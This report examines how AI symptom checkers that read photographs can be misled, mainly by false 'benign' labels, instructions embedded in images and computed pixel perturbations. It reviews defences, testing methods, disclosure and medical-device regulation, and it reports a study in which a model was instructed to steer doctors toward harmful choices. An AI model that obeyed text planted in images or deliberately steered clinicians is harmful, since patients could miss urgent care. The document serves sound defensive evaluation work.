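
Most of these measures look more effective against old attacks than against new ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. The attack success rates originally reported for most of these defences were near zero. The researchers designed attacks for each defence, using automated search, reinforcement learning and a competition with more than 500 human participants, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

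Two of the defences resemble the warnings above. One is to mark the trusted text and tell the model to pay special attention to it, and the other is to repeat the user's request after the untrusted material. Standard attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search designed to beat the defences succeeded more than 95% of the time.

In an earlier study with a similar result, Zhan and colleagues defeated all eight defences they tested, with success rates above 50%, according to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026).

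All of this work used text, and Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker ample computing resources, more than a skin cream seller has. But pictures give an attacker extra options. The researchers found automated methods that follow a model's gradients unreliable for text, but for pixel changes these methods need little computation and work better than attacks devised by people.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested defences with an automated attacker that learned from its failures and made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from models. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all leaked everything with their default safety settings. One kind of defence held. A filter in ordinary program code checked each answer before delivery and allowed no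 leaks in 15,000 attacks.

Such a filter works well for secrets because the program has a list of what must not appear. A symptom checker has no list of wrong diagnoses, but it can still use a filter for questions with a definite answer, such as whether the model is about to email someone or whether its advice is less urgent than the user's typed symptoms require.

### Second opinions from a machine

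Repeating a question is a poor test for tampering because it reveals only the random variation between answers, whereas a false label pushes every answer in the same direction. In the study by Güler and colleagues, a check for inconsistent answers would have flagged the untouched pictures more often than the altered ones. In the Mount Sinai study, Omar and colleagues tried to reduce the randomness with a setting that makes the output as predictable as possible, but found no significant improvement.

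Stated confidence fails as a defence for a related reason. The label that produced the diagnosis can also raise the confidence score, because the model processes the label before writing the score.

A second model gives some protection only if the attack affects it differently. *Beyond Pattern Matching* recommends using disagreement between models as a signal that attackers cannot easily control. This is plausible for perturbations, which often transfer poorly between models. Checking for disagreement would have failed against the labels on the skin lesions, because models from three different companies nearly always gave the same wrong answer. Models sometimes flag a problem unprompted, but Gemini 2.5 Pro only occasionally flagged the inconsistent watermarks in the surgical videos that Zhang and colleagues altered.

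A better comparison runs one model on two versions of the picture, one of them with the text masked. If the answers differ, the words probably caused the difference. The results of Güler and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how well this would work. The first column of figures counts melanomas that the model recognises when the text is masked but classifies as benign when the false label "benign" is visible in a corner. The second counts harmless moles that the model classifies as malignant when the text is masked but as benign when the same label, now true, is visible. The estimate assumes that masking the text restores the model's answer for the unaltered picture, and that a model is as likely to follow a true label as a false one.

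| | False labels caught | True labels questioned |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 of 26 | 9 of 26 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 of 26 | 6 of 26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 of 26 | 0 of 26 |

The comparison depends on how well the model assesses the skin without any text. Gemini missed most of the melanomas even without a label, so in those cases both versions of the picture would produce the same false reassurance. For Claude, the comparison would catch most of the false labels but also flag about a third of the true ones. A false alarm does little harm if the app only tells the user that the text and the picture don't seem to match. An attacker can defeat the comparison with text that the detector misses, because that text then appears in both versions.

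### Limiting what a wrong answer can do

Some attacks will get through, but a product can limit the damage they do. Willison (2026) accepted that the way developers train their models now makes prompt injection much harder, but still advised against any system in which an attack could cause irreversible damage. He was discussing a case in which 6,000 attempts had failed, and said this did not guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would also fail.

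The simplest restriction for a symptom checker is to deny the model access to medical records, email and other apps while it processes an uploaded picture. This is less convenient for the user, and the model loses a medical history that might improve its answer. Using two models reduces these losses. The first sees the picture, has no tools, and can only fill in a form with fixed options, for example "border: regular, irregular or unclear". The second has access to the records but never receives the picture. A command in the picture to email someone's medications cannot pass through a field with three options, but a wrong description can, so the design protects the records better than the diagnosis.

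Ordinary code should also ask the user to confirm any action that sends data or changes an appointment. It makes sense to reserve confirmations for these actions, because people who see them too often will approve them without reading or turn them off.

A similar rule can apply to the advice. The software sets a minimum level of urgency from the symptoms the user types, and the photograph can raise that level but never lower it. A mole that has darkened over the summer needs an examination whatever the photograph shows, so the software would tell the woman to have it examined even if a hidden instruction, a yellow lamp or a perturbation made it look harmless. Code can enforce the rule if the model reports urgency as a level on a fixed scale, but the code must also check that the accompanying text does not contradict that level.

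Such a rule would also guard against ordinary mistakes. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reports that a widely used consumer health tool may fail to direct people to emergency care in a significant number of serious cases. General disclaimers are a weaker substitute. AuntMinnie's *AI chatbots aren't giving patients safety warnings for imaging exams* describes a Stanford-led study that found these warnings became significantly less common between 2022 and 2025.

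The rule would cause unnecessary appointments. In the invented group of 1,000 moles from the first section, the app cleared 751, of which 10 were dangerous. If the tool sent all 751 people to a doctor, it would take about 75 appointments to find each missed lesion. Setting the minimum from typed symptoms would reduce that number, but would miss some people with a dangerous mole and no symptoms to report. The rule also does not protect against users who want a false alarm, such as someone seeking a sick note or a prescription, and malicious software could alter the typed symptoms along with the picture.

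### Review by a doctor

Clusmann and colleagues recommend that people double-check highly critical decisions. How much this helps depends on what the reviewer sees. Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026), in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, asked 225 physicians from 42 countries to make decisions about neurocritical care cases with help from an AI model. Without knowing it, each physician used the same model under two sets of instructions, one to steer them towards the correct options and the other to steer them towards harmful ones.

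The share of harmful decisions rose from 2% to 49%, and the share of correct ones fell from 83% to 25%. Clinical experience gave no clear protection. Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision with the adversarial model, 141 reported nothing unusual, and only two physicians suspected systematic steering or manipulation.

The experiment suggests that a doctor who merely approves the model's conclusion is hard to rely on as a safeguard. However, it did not involve manipulated photographs, and a model that deliberately argues for a harmful option over several turns is more persuasive than a single wrong answer about a mole. The reviewer should look at the photograph, with any text masked, and record a judgement before reading the model's answer. For suspected melanoma, an in-person examination is better still.

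Human review takes more of doctors' time than a free chatbot can easily provide. If one in a thousand of the 300 million people who ask ChatGPT health questions each week sent a photograph, and each review took five minutes, the total would be 25,000 hours a week, the work of about 625 full-time doctors. Human review is more realistic for the small share of cases in which the tool's answer would release a prescription or a payment, or in which the picture and the typed symptoms suggest different levels of urgency.

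## How to test a tool that accepts photographs

A maker who adds these defences still has to test whether they work in the finished product. The test mainly compares the tool's answers to the same photographs with and without tampering, as described earlier. The result depends on which photographs the tester picks, what else differs between the two submissions and how the tester scores the answers.

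### The attacker and the product

The tester first writes down a threat model, because it determines what the test should change. The tester changes only the picture to imitate the skin cream seller, but also changes the typed symptoms to imitate a customer seeking a prescription. The tester also decides in advance which answers count as a success, because a person looking for something alarming afterwards can find it in almost any set of chatbot answers.

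The test has to cover the product people use. *SkinAgent AI* (2026), which describes a research prototype for skincare advice, evaluates the image models separately from the surrounding system so that good image classification is not mistaken for evidence that the product is reliable. The setting can make a very large difference. VentureBeat reported tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a coding task but not in a graphical interface.

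Testing a model through its programming interface leaves out the app's resizing, metadata handling, content filter and system prompt. Güler and colleagues avoided this by using the companies' public websites. Each submission needs a new chat with memory turned off, because an earlier picture can affect the answer to a later one. If the product connects to medical records, the tester should fill a test account with invented ones. The tool's maker can also save the exact copy of the picture that reaches the model, which an outside tester cannot see.

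### Photographs with confirmed diagnoses

The photographs should look like those that people send, and the tester has to know the right answer, which for a suspected melanoma requires a biopsy. Few collections meet both conditions. For *IMCBench*, Xenochristou, Joshi and colleagues (2026) drew on a public set of 656 clinical photographs with biopsy results, whose creators chose them to cover a range of skin tones. After excluding pictures with obvious artefacts such as rulers, they had 285, of which 39.3% showed the two darkest skin types. But such a set includes only lesions that a doctor thought worth a biopsy. The SCIN collection has volunteers' own photographs, but its diagnoses are dermatologists' opinions of those pictures.

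A tester may therefore have to collect new photographs, for example by asking patients to photograph a lesion at home before their appointment and then waiting for the laboratory result. Another advantage of new photographs is that no model can have been trained on them. The set needs enough urgent cases in each group of skin tones for the tester to report results for each group separately, and it should include conditions other than moles, such as infections and drug reactions.

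Before altering any pictures, the tester has to check that they don't already give away the diagnosis. *MedQA-MM* (2026) lists ways this can happen, including captions, highlighted answers in screenshots, file names and alternative text. If a file is called "melanoma_014" and the product passes that name to the model, the score on the unaltered pictures will be too high, and the effect of adding a false label will be hard to interpret.

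Generated photographs can show the same person with and without a disease, which real ones cannot. Banerjee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Trick-or-Treat*, used an image generator to make 80 photographs for 40 conditions. For each condition, one picture showed a sign of the disease and the other showed the same person with something less serious, such as purple nail polish instead of blue nails from lack of oxygen. Physicians reviewed the pictures in several rounds, but they could not rule out artefacts that are invisible to people and might affect a model's answer. Nor can anyone confirm the diagnosis in a generated picture with a test such as a biopsy. Such pictures are a useful supplement to real ones, particularly for rare conditions.

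### Several versions of one picture

Suppose the woman's mole turns out to be a melanoma and she allows a tester to use her photograph. The tester could submit the following versions.

| Version | What it measures |
|---|---|
| The original, several times | How much the answer varies by chance |
| No photograph, only her question | How much the answer depends on the picture |
| The original, opened and saved again | The effect of the editing software |
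| Neutral text, such as "left arm", in the corner | The effect of any text in that position |
| The true label "malignant" | How far the tool follows honest labels |
| The false label "benign" | The effect of the false claim |
| An embedded instruction | Whether the tool obeys text in the picture |
| Random noise | The effect of ordinary pixel changes |
| A computed perturbation of the same strength | The additional effect of the computation |

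The neutral version should match the false label in length, size, colour and position. *Med-R2* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used a similar comparison with hints in questions about CT and MRI scans. When asked to recognise a lesion, the medical model Hulu-Med-14B was 87.8% accurate with helpful hints, 60.2% with neutral ones and 27.9% with misleading ones. A tester who compared only the helpful and misleading hints would attribute the whole 60-point loss to deception, although about 28 of those points came from removing the help.

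Harmless marks are worth testing in their own right. *VLM-RobustBench* covers watermarks, borders and resizing artefacts, and reports that harmless changes of this general kind can dominate a model's worst failures. Suitable marks to add to skin photographs would be a pen circle around a mole, a plaster at the edge of the frame and a phone's date stamp.

Chance variation differs between systems, so the tester has to measure it for each one. *ModaLens* (2026) gave a medical model written reports with either the original image or a substitute, and counted how often the answer changed. Over 3,199 cases, the answer changed 45 times in one run and 44 times in a repeat. GPT-5.4 was much less stable on the unlabelled skin lesions described earlier. *ModaLens* also found that placing the text before the image raised the rate of changes from 1.41% to 2.84%, so every version should present the text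 and image in the same order.

### Five measures

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Change in sensitivity | Sensitivity for urgent conditions on altered photographs, minus sensitivity on the originals |
| Harmful change in triage | Share of pairs in which adequate advice becomes less urgent than the condition requires |
| Attack success beyond baseline | How often altered photographs produce the attacker's intended answer, minus how often the control version does |
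| Detection rate | Share of altered photographs that the tool flags as suspicious |
| False alarms on honest uploads | Share of honest photographs that the tool flags as suspicious or refuses |

The honest uploads should include photographs with accurate labels, scars, tattoos or poor lighting, because a defence is most likely to mistake these for tampering. Attacks are probably rare, so even a low false alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose one upload in 10,000 carries an attack, and a detector catches 90% of attacks but wrongly flags 1% of honest pictures. Among a million uploads, it would catch 90 of the 100 attacks and flag about 10,000 honest pictures, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real.

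The rate of successful attacks can also be much higher than the rate of serious harm. *MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) tested models on text-only medical questions with planted instructions and had an AI judge grade each answer for harm on a scale from 0 to 4. When the instructions were in a retrieved document, 59.4% of answers from the open model Qwen-2.5-32B reached level 2, the threshold for a successful attack, but only 1.6% reached level 3, the threshold for serious harm. For example, an attack succeeds if a hidden instruction makes a symptom checker mention a skin cream, though the patient may lose only the price of the cream. The harm is greater if the answer also tells her to use the cream instead of seeing a doctor, because she may then miss months of treatment.

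### A label that raises accuracy

Suppose a tester submits 1,000 photographs, 30 of which show urgent conditions. On the originals, the tool's sensitivity is 60% and its specificity is 65%, close to what Claude Opus 4.7 achieved on unaltered images in the study by Güler and colleagues. The tester then writes "benign" on every photograph, as a careless attacker might. The tool follows the label 97% of the time and otherwise answers as it would have without the label. The table shows expected numbers, so some are fractions.

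| | Original photographs | "Benign" on every photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent, flagged | 18 | 0.5 |
| Urgent, missed | 12 | 29.5 |
| Not urgent, flagged | 339.5 | 10.2 |
| Not urgent, cleared | 630.5 | 959.8 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 2% |
| Specificity | 65% | 99% |
| Overall accuracy | 65% | 96% |

Sensitivity falls to 0.03 × 60% = 1.8%, so the tool misses nearly every urgent case. But overall accuracy rises by 31 points, so a maker who monitored accuracy alone would conclude that the product had improved. Accuracy rises because following the label corrects about 329 false alarms among the 970 photographs for which it is true, and makes the tool miss about 17 more urgent cases among the 30 for which it is false.

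The failure also doesn't show up in another common measure, the share of flagged photographs that are urgent. That share is 5% before the attack (18 of about 358) and 5% afterwards (0.5 of about 11), because the label removes the same proportion of true and false alarms. However, the number of flags falls from about 358 to about 11, and a maker could notice that without knowing anyone's diagnosis.

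The attack success rate depends on the definition. All the figures below describe the same attack on the same 1,000 photographs.

| Definition | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of all altered photographs that the tool calls benign | 98.9% |
| Rise in that share over the originals | 34.7 points |
| Share of urgent cases missed | 98.2% |
| Rise in the share of urgent cases missed | 58.2 points |
| Share of otherwise detected urgent cases that the attack hides | 97% |
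| Share of all photographs in which the attack hides an urgent case | 1.7% |

A report should give the clean results, the 97% figure, which best describes the tool's weakness, and the 1.7% figure, which best describes the expected harm in this group. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026), a study of attacks on a healthcare system, sensibly counts an attack as successful if it moves the output away from the attack-free output in the intended direction. But the study ran each scenario only once per model and workflow, so a random change in that direction would also count.

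A test set needs both urgent and non-urgent cases, with enough urgent ones to measure sensitivity precisely. Shiroshima and Takemoto used only images of confirmed cancers, so they could not measure false alarms. If a set has only 30 urgent cases and the tool catches 18, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from about 41% to 77%. With 300 urgent cases and the same sensitivity, it would narrow to about 54% to 66%. A practical solution is to include a far higher proportion of urgent cases than a real product would receive, report sensitivity and specificity separately, and then use both to estimate how the tool would perform on a realistic mix.

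### Scoring the advice

Triage advice is harder to score than a one-word diagnosis. A study in *Nature Medicine* reported that ChatGPT Health gave insufficiently urgent advice in 51.6% of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues investigated how much such a result depends on the test in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026). They gave the original study's written cases, which had no photographs, to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The original format required the model to choose one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to an emergency department now), and banned clarifying questions.

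The emergency figure rested on four cases, two of asthma and two of a dangerous complication of diabetes. In the original format, the six models' advice on these cases was not urgent enough 17% of the time. When the researchers rewrote the cases as patients' messages, the rate was 50% if the models could answer in prose and 21% if they had to answer with a letter. Every prose answer that counted as a failure was rated C, meaning care within 24 to 48 hours. Many of these answers told the patient to be seen that day and to go to an emergency department if a test result was high or a symptom returned, but the scale had no letter for such a plan.

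The models answered anew in each format, so part of the difference could come from changes in the advice itself. A tester comparing original and altered photographs should use the product's usual answer format for both. If the product usually asks questions first, the tester can prepare the patient's replies in advance and score the advice at the end. Fraile Navarro and colleagues regard this as the most important missing experiment in this area.

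Scorers also need to notice conditions attached to the advice. In the simulated skin consultations by Xenochristou and colleagues, the average safety score was 3.24 out of 5 for malignant lesions and 3.51 for benign ones. A typical fault was to offer a harmless explanation and tell the patient to see a doctor only if the lesion had not improved in a week or two. An altered photograph might change "have this examined this week" to "have it examined if it grows". Both answers mention an examination, but the second gives the patient a reason to wait.

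Local clinicians should define what counts as urgent for each product. In *SIM-UT* (2026), experts set separate definitions for three health chatbots. The chatbot for a South African hearing programme had to identify emergencies such as severe ear pain or bleeding without treating routine questions as urgent. A Kenyan diabetes chatbot had to keep advising urgent care even when the user played down the symptoms.

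### Comparing pairs

Because every altered photograph has an original, the tester can use McNemar's test, which counts only the pairs in which one answer was right and the other wrong. Let *b* be the number of pairs in which a right answer became wrong after the alteration, and *c* the number in which a wrong answer became right. If the alteration had no effect on accuracy, each of these pairs would be equally likely to go either way. The test therefore calculates the probability that *b* + *c* fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as the observed pairs.

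Banerjee and colleagues measured how an X-ray influences a model's description of a photograph. They showed models 40 photographs without the relevant disease sign, first alone and then with an X-ray that suggested the disease. GPT-6 Astra wrongly reported a significant abnormality in 15 of the photographs when it saw them alone and in 23 when it saw them with an X-ray. It correctly described a harmless birthmark in one photograph, then called it bruising when an X-ray suggested an injury.

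The study reports a *p*-value of 0.02 for this increase, which is consistent with nine answers changing from right to wrong and one from wrong to right. Ten coin tosses can fall in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, and 22 of those are at least as uneven as nine to one, so *p* = 22 / 1,024 ≈ 0.02. Gemini 4 Argon's errors rose from 14 to 18, with a *p*-value of 0.22, which is consistent with five answers changing for the worse and one for the better. With so few changed answers, the test cannot show whether the X-rays affected Gemini less or the set of photographs was too small to reveal the effect.

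The one-word labels on skin lesions produced much clearer results. In each of the nine comparisons by Güler and colleagues, the answers for 30 to 33 lesions changed from right to wrong, and at most one changed from wrong to right. All the *p*-values were below one in ten million.

The tester should run the test on the urgent cases alone, where all 17 or so changes are harmful. Running it on all 1,000 photographs would repeat the mistake in the worked example. About 329 answers would go from wrong to right and 17 from right to wrong, which is overwhelming evidence that the label improves accuracy.

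The tester should combine repeated answers about one photograph before analysing them, because they are not separate pairs. Güler and colleagues took the majority of three answers. A tester who makes many comparisons also needs a stricter significance threshold, because some differences will look significant by chance. Güler and colleagues divided the usual 0.05 by nine.

### No failures in 300 trials

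If a tool passes every trial, the true failure rate could still be above zero. Suppose it fails with probability *p* on each independent trial. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that remains reasonably compatible with a perfect score:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 / *n*

By the rule of three, a tool that completes 300 trials without a failure could still have a failure rate of about 3 / 300, or 1%. At that rate, a service that receives 300,000 photographs a week could fail on about 3,000 of them. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the tester would need 3,000 trials without a failure. Submitting each of 30 photographs ten times does not count as 300 independent trials, because a photograph that passes once will often pass again.

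Both calculations treat the tested pictures as a random sample of the pictures the tool will receive, so neither puts an upper limit on a determined attacker's success. The assumption may be roughly true of blurred photographs or honest mistakes, but an attacker looks for a picture that works. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, someone who made 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success, and the skin cream seller could post the successful picture for everyone. Attackers can also invent a method that was not in the test, and its success rate could be anything.

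A limit estimated in one setting also may not hold in another. If the 200 failed attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding task had been independent, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the success rate for that task at 1.5%. That limit did not hold for the graphical interface.

### Adding an attacker who learns

A test of a defence therefore needs adaptive attackers. Newer work also shows the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks that Nasr and colleagues found. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) used only text and a small open model. In its tests, adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against defences that had stopped most fixed ones. *PIArena* (2026) found a similar gap across nearly all the defences it tested, and concludes that testing with fixed templates gives a false sense of security.

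An adaptive attack can also fail because the attacker's software does not work. *RAISED* (2026) tested its defence with an automated attacker, but the attacker received no signal it could use to improve its attempts, so the paper does not present the result as evidence of robustness. A simple precaution is to run the attacker on an undefended version of the product first. If it cannot beat that version, its failure against the defence is little evidence that the defence works.

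A test report should state how many attempts the attacker had, how long those attempts took, what the attacker could see and how success grew with more attempts. Human testers should take part, since they may think of a handwritten note or an odd camera angle that a program would not try. The conclusion then covers only that level of effort, for example that two testers failed to hide a melanoma in five days.

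Makers often change a product's models, prompts and image processing, sometimes without announcing it. After each change, the maker should repeat a fixed set of tests to see whether an old weakness has returned. It should also add new attacks, because developers can tune a product to a fixed set without making it safer. The fixed set should stay private for the same reason. Every result should be recorded with the date and, if the product displays one, the version number.

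### VSF-Med

*VSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2025) is one of the broadest tests of medical vision-language models against attacks. It made more than 30,000 variants of 5,000 chest X-rays from a public hospital collection. Some variants had text attacks in ten categories, such as planted instructions and requests for false certainty. Others had images altered with noise, checkerboard patches, random arrows or hidden data. Two AI judges, GPT-4o-mini and a Claude model, rated each answer from 0 to 4 on eight kinds of vulnerability, for a total between 0 and 32.

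The framework is usefully broad, and anyone can rerun it because the data and code are public. It also tests whether an attack affects later answers, which many studies omit. But the scores are hard to translate into risk because the main results are shifts in standard deviations, such as 0.74 for prompt injection. That figure measures how far the ratings rose relative to their usual spread, not how many collapsed lungs or pneumonias the model missed.

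The ranking of models is also doubtful. Sadanandan and Behzadan chose the text attacks that had the strongest effect on Llama 3.2 11B, and the vision version of that model was then the most vulnerable of the five they tested. This choice may explain some of its poor result.

The paper's evidence on the judges is contradictory. It reports correlations between the two judges above 0.82 on all eight ratings in one place, but a range from 0.22 to 0.76 in another. It also reports average differences of 3.06 to 6.32 points, although two ratings on a scale from 0 to 4 cannot differ by more than 4.

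VSF-Med's main limitation for testing a consumer product is that it uses only X-rays, which vary much less than patients' photographs. Most of its visual changes are also closer to image damage than to adversarial perturbations, because they weren't computed against a particular model. They had little effect, with an average shift of 0.06 standard deviations for visual jailbreaks.

### Newer frameworks

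| Framework | What it tests | Main gaps for consumer photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Sadanandan and Behzadan | Text attacks and altered chest X-rays | No phone photographs, no sensitivity for urgent conditions |
| Lee, Jang and Choi | 9,697 medical questions, some with planted instructions | No images |
| Xenochristou and colleagues | Simulated chats with real skin photographs | No attacker, no penalty for most false alarms |
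| Ma and colleagues | Helpful, neutral and misleading hints about scans | CT and MRI only |
| *MedFM-Robust* | 40 kinds of image damage across eight types of medical image | No adaptive attacker |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Generated photographs paired with real X-rays | No attacker, no triage advice |

The simulated chats come closest to ordinary use. Xenochristou and colleagues ran 1,240 conversations with eight models, varying how anxious, cooperative or accurate the simulated patient was. They degraded the images in 25 of the 155 cases with faults such as blur and poor lighting. Testers could extend the framework by adding false labels and embedded instructions to the same photographs. They would also need to change the scoring, because the safety score penalises urgent referrals for harmless lesions only if they are alarmist, so a tool that sent almost everyone to a doctor could score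 well.

MPIB measures false refusals. For the medical model Meditron-70B, the strongest combination of defences raised refusals of harmless questions from 16.0% to 33.6%. A test that reported only successful attacks would miss this increase.

Other red-teaming projects, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail, concern language models in general. *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (2026) combines several kinds of medical risk because most earlier efforts covered isolated areas or used few prompts. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, propose dynamic red-teaming to address the shortcomings of existing benchmarks.

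No published framework appears to combine patients' own photographs, confirmed diagnoses, all four kinds of problem image, triage advice and an adaptive attacker in tests of a finished consumer product. A tester can take most of these parts from existing work, but has to collect the photographs separately.

### AI judges and clinicians

A test that runs nine versions of each of 1,000 photographs three times produces 27,000 answers. Clinicians can't read them all, so most large studies use a language model as a judge. This works reasonably well for narrow questions. Jiang and colleagues compared their judge with dermatologists and found agreement of between about 0.87 and 0.92, on a measure where 1 is perfect.

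Broader judgements are less reliable. Xenochristou and colleagues had two clinicians score 35 conversations for safety, then revised the judges' instructions to bring their scores closer to the clinicians'. The share of scores within one point rose from 74.3% to 88.6%, which matched the agreement between the two clinicians. But they measured the improvement on the same 35 conversations that guided the revisions, so agreement on new ones may be lower. One point is also a large margin on a scale from 1 to 5.

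In Lee, Jang and Choi's main experiment, the scoring software could not read 27.2% of the judge's outputs. The researchers counted these as unsafe to be cautious, and also reported results without them. The headline rates of harm therefore partly reflect faults in the judge.

Clinicians also disagree, sometimes with a test's official answers. Fraile Navarro and colleagues asked a physician to check a small sample weighted towards difficult answers. In 15 disputed cases, the physician always agreed with at least one AI judge about what the model had recommended, but agreed with the official answer about the right urgency in only six, so some of the model's apparent errors were disagreements between doctors.

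A judge that receives the altered photograph in a test of attacks is as vulnerable as the supervisor model in the oncology experiment. It is safer to give the judge only the tool's answer and the confirmed diagnosis, after removing any instruction the tool copied into its answer. The judge should also come from a different company than the tested model where possible, and should not know which version of the photograph produced the answer. Banerjee and colleagues used a single judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and one of the three models they tested was also a Claude model.

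Clinicians' time is best spent on the cases that decide the result. At least two clinicians, also unaware of which version they are reviewing, could check every urgent case in which the AI judge found a change of advice, and a random sample of the rest to estimate how many changes it missed. A third could settle disagreements. The report should give the rate of disagreement so that readers can compare it with the size of the attack's effect.

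### Disclosing a weakness

A tester who finds a picture that makes a symptom checker overlook melanomas should report it privately to the maker before publishing. The report should include the date, the product version, the test conditions, the number of attempts and enough examples for the maker to reproduce the fault. In software security, researchers often give a company about 90 days to respond. If people are already using the attack, a shorter deadline makes sense and the tester should also warn the regulator.

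The maker may be unable to fix the problem completely, because a model trained to resist one instruction or pattern can remain vulnerable to others. The maker can still change the product quickly, for example by masking text in skin photographs or preventing a picture from lowering the urgency of the advice. The tester should then repeat the adaptive attack on the changed product, because a fix that stops only the reported picture is of little value.

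Publishing the threat model, measures and overall results lets others judge the risk without giving them a working attack. Researchers differ on how much more to release. Sadanandan and Behzadan published their attack templates and code, which makes their work easy to check but also easy to misuse. Lee, Jang and Choi removed the planted instructions for retrieved documents before releasing their benchmark, and reconstructing them exactly requires a separate file. Withholding material makes sense for pictures that can mislead a product patients are using, but it achieves much less for a one-word label, which anyone can copy from a description of the experiment.

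Testers also have to keep test material away from patients. They should use test accounts, avoid real medical records and never post altered pictures where someone might save one and upload it in good faith. Testers who use photographs of real patients need consent that covers alteration, because a published picture of a melanoma with "benign" written beside it could make a model later trained on it less accurate.

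## What regulators and security standards ask for

The law requires makers to test a symptom checker against adversarial or misleading images only in some cases, depending mainly on whether the tool is a medical device. US, EU and UK law all start with the maker's intended purpose for the product, so two apps could run the same model on the same photograph of a mole and only one might be a medical device.

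### When a photo reader is a medical device

In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges that intent from labels and advertising, and can also consider the product's design and how the company sells it. A disclaimer counts as evidence but isn't decisive. If a company promises that its app will catch skin cancer early, the app is still a device even if the company describes the results as educational in the small print.

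In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports medical decisions. The exemption has four conditions, and a symptom checker that analyses photographs fails the first. That condition excludes software intended to process or analyse medical images, according to the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), and the FDA treats dermatology photographs as medical images. The exemption also covers only tools for health professionals, who must be able to check the basis of a recommendation themselves, so it does not cover symptom checkers for patients.

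FDA revised its guidance on the exemption for clinical decision support software in January 2026, but the exemption still does not cover software that interprets photographs. The revised guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), says that the agency's existing policies still cover device software for patients and caregivers. The American College of Radiology reads the guidance as confirming that online AI services that interpret medical images for consumers generally fall within FDA's jurisdiction.

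FDA also leaves low-risk "general wellness" products largely alone. Their makers must avoid claims that imply diagnosis or treatment, as the law firm AGG explains in *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*. An app that uses a selfie to suggest a moisturiser for dry skin might qualify, but one that sorts moles by cancer risk would not.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation also relies on the maker's stated purpose, including statements in advertisements. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa or higher, so an outside body must assess it before sale. It belongs in class III, the highest, if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm, as a missed melanoma can.

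Great Britain still uses regulations from 2002, based on older EU law. They define a device in much the same way but place a lot of stand-alone software in the lowest class, where makers certify their own products. The UK regulator, the MHRA, has long planned to move riskier software into higher classes.

| Product | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot with a disclaimer | Unsettled | Probably not a device, unless the maker promotes it for diagnosis | Probably not a device, with the same exception |
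| Consumer app that rates moles for cancer risk | Device | Device, class IIa or higher | Device, possibly in the lowest class |
| Clinic's triage tool for skin photographs | Device | Device, class IIa or higher | Device, with the class depending on its stated purpose |

It is harder to determine whether the chatbot is a medical device. OpenAI says its health product is meant to support medical care, not to diagnose or treat. But if the woman uploads her photograph and asks whether the mole is dangerous, the chatbot's answer may serve the same purpose as the skin app's. Even if the chatbot doesn't qualify for the 2016 exemption, it is a device only if it meets the definition of one.

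In August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI, which writes free text or produces images. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), by the law firm Covington, lists whether a tool counts as a medical device first among the points left open. According to FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the paper is for discussion only and proposes no change in policy. Covington notes that FDA's earlier work on AI devices also began with a discussion paper, in 2019, and that key guidance took years to follow.

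Few generative AI products have gone through device review. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, but the consultancy Innolitics says in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) that FDA cleared a product from UpDoc in December 2025. A language model handles that product's conversation, with a fixed protocol behind it. Both accounts could be right if the product had been cleared but was not yet on sale.

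### Security rules for devices

US law has required security plans for internet-connected medical devices since 2023. The maker must show how it will find and fix weaknesses after sale, and must list the device's software components. The FDA's cybersecurity guidance, finalised in June 2025, describes the evidence the agency expects, including a threat model and the results of penetration tests, in which testers try to break into the device. Both the skin app and the clinic's tool would normally fall under these rules.

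Most of this concerns familiar weaknesses, such as an intruder who reaches the device over a network. FDA's guidance on AI-enabled device software, published as a draft in January 2025, is more relevant to altered photographs because its list of AI-specific threats includes model evasion, in which an attacker crafts an input to produce a wrong classification. Neither guidance document is binding, but a maker who ignores one has to persuade FDA's reviewers some other way.

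The discussion paper would go further if its ideas became policy. It suggests ten areas for testing the finished product, and Innolitics reports that one covers prompt injection and other adversarial prompts. A tool could fail in that area by following planted instructions or by refusing too many legitimate requests. Another area covers robustness, and its examples include repeated runs and reworded questions. Innolitics's summary doesn't mention false labels or computed pixel changes, so a maker could follow the examples without ever testing an altered photograph.

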